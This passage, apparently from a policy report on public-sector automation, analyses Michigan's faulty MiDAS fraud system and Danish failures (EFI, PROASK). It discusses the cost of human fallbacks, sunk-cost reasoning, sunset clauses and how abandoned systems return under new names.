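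In its first quarter with MiDAS, the agency recovered $63 million in overpayments, twice as much as in the quarter before. The state later reviewed more than 20,000 of the fraud findings and judged 93% of them wrong. It had to refund nearly $21 million, and in 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

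The agency ended the automatic findings in August 2015, and staff have since had to investigate and decide each fraud case. In January 2017 the governor signed a law that made this permanent (Associated Press, 2017). But the agency still needed MiDAS for the rest of its work, and it extended the supplier's contract a year at a time.

In 2019 the governor appointed Steve Gray, a law professor who had helped expose the false accusations, to run the agency. The following spring the pandemic brought 1.7 million claims, and the system flagged 540,000 of them for possible fraud, which froze payments for weeks or months. Some of the flagged claims were fraudulent, filed by criminals in other people's names. But Gray told lawmakers that the software created needless problems that only a phone call could resolve, and the phone lines were overloaded. The supplier's contract was about to expire, and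 Gray acknowledged that the state was not well placed to replace the supplier in time, according to Bridge Michigan.

In 2023 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency hired the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million, a figure reported by Bridge Michigan. The agency scheduled the part that handles benefits for summer 2026, according to its *Employers can get an early look at UIA's upcoming computer system* (2025). It had stopped the most harmful use of MiDAS within two years of its launch, but did not plan to finish replacing the whole system until about thirteen years after the launch.

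### What a fallback costs

The 432 jobs Michigan cut cost $35 million a year, or about $81,000 each, which suggests what it would have cost to keep more people. Rhode Island, which was laying off similar staff that summer, needed $4.6 million to keep 65 people for another year, or about $71,000 each.

Keeping a tenth of the 432 workers would have cost Michigan about $3.5 million a year. Each of those 43 people would have had to check about 540 of the 2014 fraud cases, or two to three per working day, before the agency demanded any money. Keeping them for the 22 months in which MiDAS decided alone would have cost about $6.4 million, less than a third of the later settlement. The estimate is rough, partly because the 432 included part-time workers and experienced investigators cost more. Michigan would also have had to find the money itself, since federal funding was falling. A fallback therefore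 needs its own line in the budget, or it will be cut in the next round of savings.

Staff also have to stay in practice, most simply by handling a random share of cases without the software. In the earlier worked example, a model saved a benefits office about 1,670 hours of reading a year. If staff continued to read one application in twenty, the office would give up only about 84 of those hours and would have an up-to-date baseline. Once a year, it could also switch the model off for a week to find out whether the remaining staff can train colleagues and cope with the queue.

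According to Rigsrevisionen, SKAT had no satisfactory disaster recovery plans for EFI. The consultancy Accenture, which reviewed EFI and advised closing it, suggested looking into a minimal temporary system, work that belongs before a launch. In *The Danish Ministry of Taxation debt collection*, Netcompany, which supplied the successor, dates that system's first release to May 2017, about a year and a half after the auditors reported the decision to close EFI. Even then, according to a later Rigsrevisionen audit, the state could not move the old debts across until the new system was fully developed.

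Critics can reasonably say that a fallback wastes scarce money, because caseworkers kept ready for a failure that may never happen could be shortening a queue today. Pension offices don't keep clerks who can calculate every pension by hand, and requiring them to would be silly. For a system that calculates reliably, a second supplier and a usable copy of the data are a better fallback than people.

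The right size for a fallback depends on what happens when the software stops. If a fraud model goes wrong, the office can make fewer checks for a while, choosing cases at random, and most claimants will not notice. Spending much on a fallback for it would be wasteful. If a payment system goes wrong, people cannot pay their rent, so the office needs a way to pay everyone, even a crude one, such as repeating last month's payment and correcting it later.

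Losing the fallback can also make it harder to repair the software. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, describes an automation project after which application refusals rose by 50%. The remaining staff had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left.

### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money that a body has already spent and cannot get back, whether or not it continues the project. That money should not affect the decision, so it is a mistake to continue just to avoid "wasting" it. Suppose an agency has spent €4 million on a system, needs another €1 million to finish it, and now expects benefits of €800,000. Finishing would lose a further €200,000, so the agency should stop. If it expected benefits of €1.5 million, it should finish, even though the project as a whole would lose money.

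Future costs count when a public body decides whether to drop an automated system, including the termination fee, staff retraining and delays during the changeover. It was reasonable for Michigan to extend its contract in 2019 for $4.28 million, because it had no other way to pay claimants.

Officials often combine money already spent and the cost of stopping in one figure. In Denmark, consultants advised the agency that handles workplace injury claims to close its new system, PROASK. The system was meant to save staff time, but an analysis found that it would need more employees than the one it replaced. The Copenhagen Post's *New governmental IT disaster raises old questions* put the cost of closing it at no less than 164 million kroner. If the agency had already spent most of that money, continuing would not have recovered it, and closing the system cost much less than the figure suggested.

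A sunset clause counters the habit of continuing to use a system by ending permission on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott recommends such clauses for AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The person deciding whether to renew should not be the one who bought the system, and should have to answer whether the body would buy it today, at today's price, knowing how it has performed.

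Michigan had something close to a sunset date, since its contract expired every year, but it renewed each time because it had nothing to change to. A sunset date needs a fallback and a review early enough for the body to act on it. If a replacement takes three years to buy and install, the review should take place about three years before the sunset date, because a review three months before can only lead to an extension. Tools that are easy to switch off can be reviewed much closer to the date.

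Sunset clauses can also end a useful system by accident, for example because the responsible official is ill or a council runs out of time. A short extension, perhaps three months, would prevent this if a senior official has to publish the reason and cannot use it twice in a row.

### How abandoned systems come back

A public body's decision to stop using a product binds only that body, and often covers only that product. If a city's IT department rejects a tool, the city's police may still buy it, sometimes by adopting a contract that another government has already signed. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often did not renegotiate such contracts, so the second buyer may be left with terms written for another government.

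The function can also return under a new name. Redden and colleagues record that the Los Angeles police dropped two predictive policing programmes, LASER in 2018 and PredPol in 2020. In 2021 the Guardian reported that a new effort shared many of their flaws. In Michigan, the same software began mass flagging again in 2020, five years after the agency stopped the automatic fraud findings. The agency also promises "robust anti-fraud protections" in Deloitte's replacement for that software.

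Those protections may be good, and an unemployment agency needs some defence against fraud. Michigan's best protection against a repeat is the 2017 law, because it requires a person to verify a finding of fraud, whoever supplies the software. A ban on MiDAS alone would have become irrelevant when the contract changed.

Conditions for reopening a decision work similarly if a body attaches them to the task. An agency that abandons a fraud model could write that no software may select claims for investigation until a test on the agency's own recent cases shows that fewer than one in three flags is false, and someone other than the buyer has checked the result. A supplier could meet those conditions with a better product but not by renaming the old one.

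The purchasing department needs the list of conditions as much as the team that dropped the system, because it sees new contracts, extensions and gifts. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes that bodies authorise each use of a system separately, including any new use they want to add later. This would catch a tool adopted for one purpose and then used for another. The hardest case is a feature added in a routine update. The body can hold it to the same conditions only if the contract lets it keep the feature switched off until they are met.
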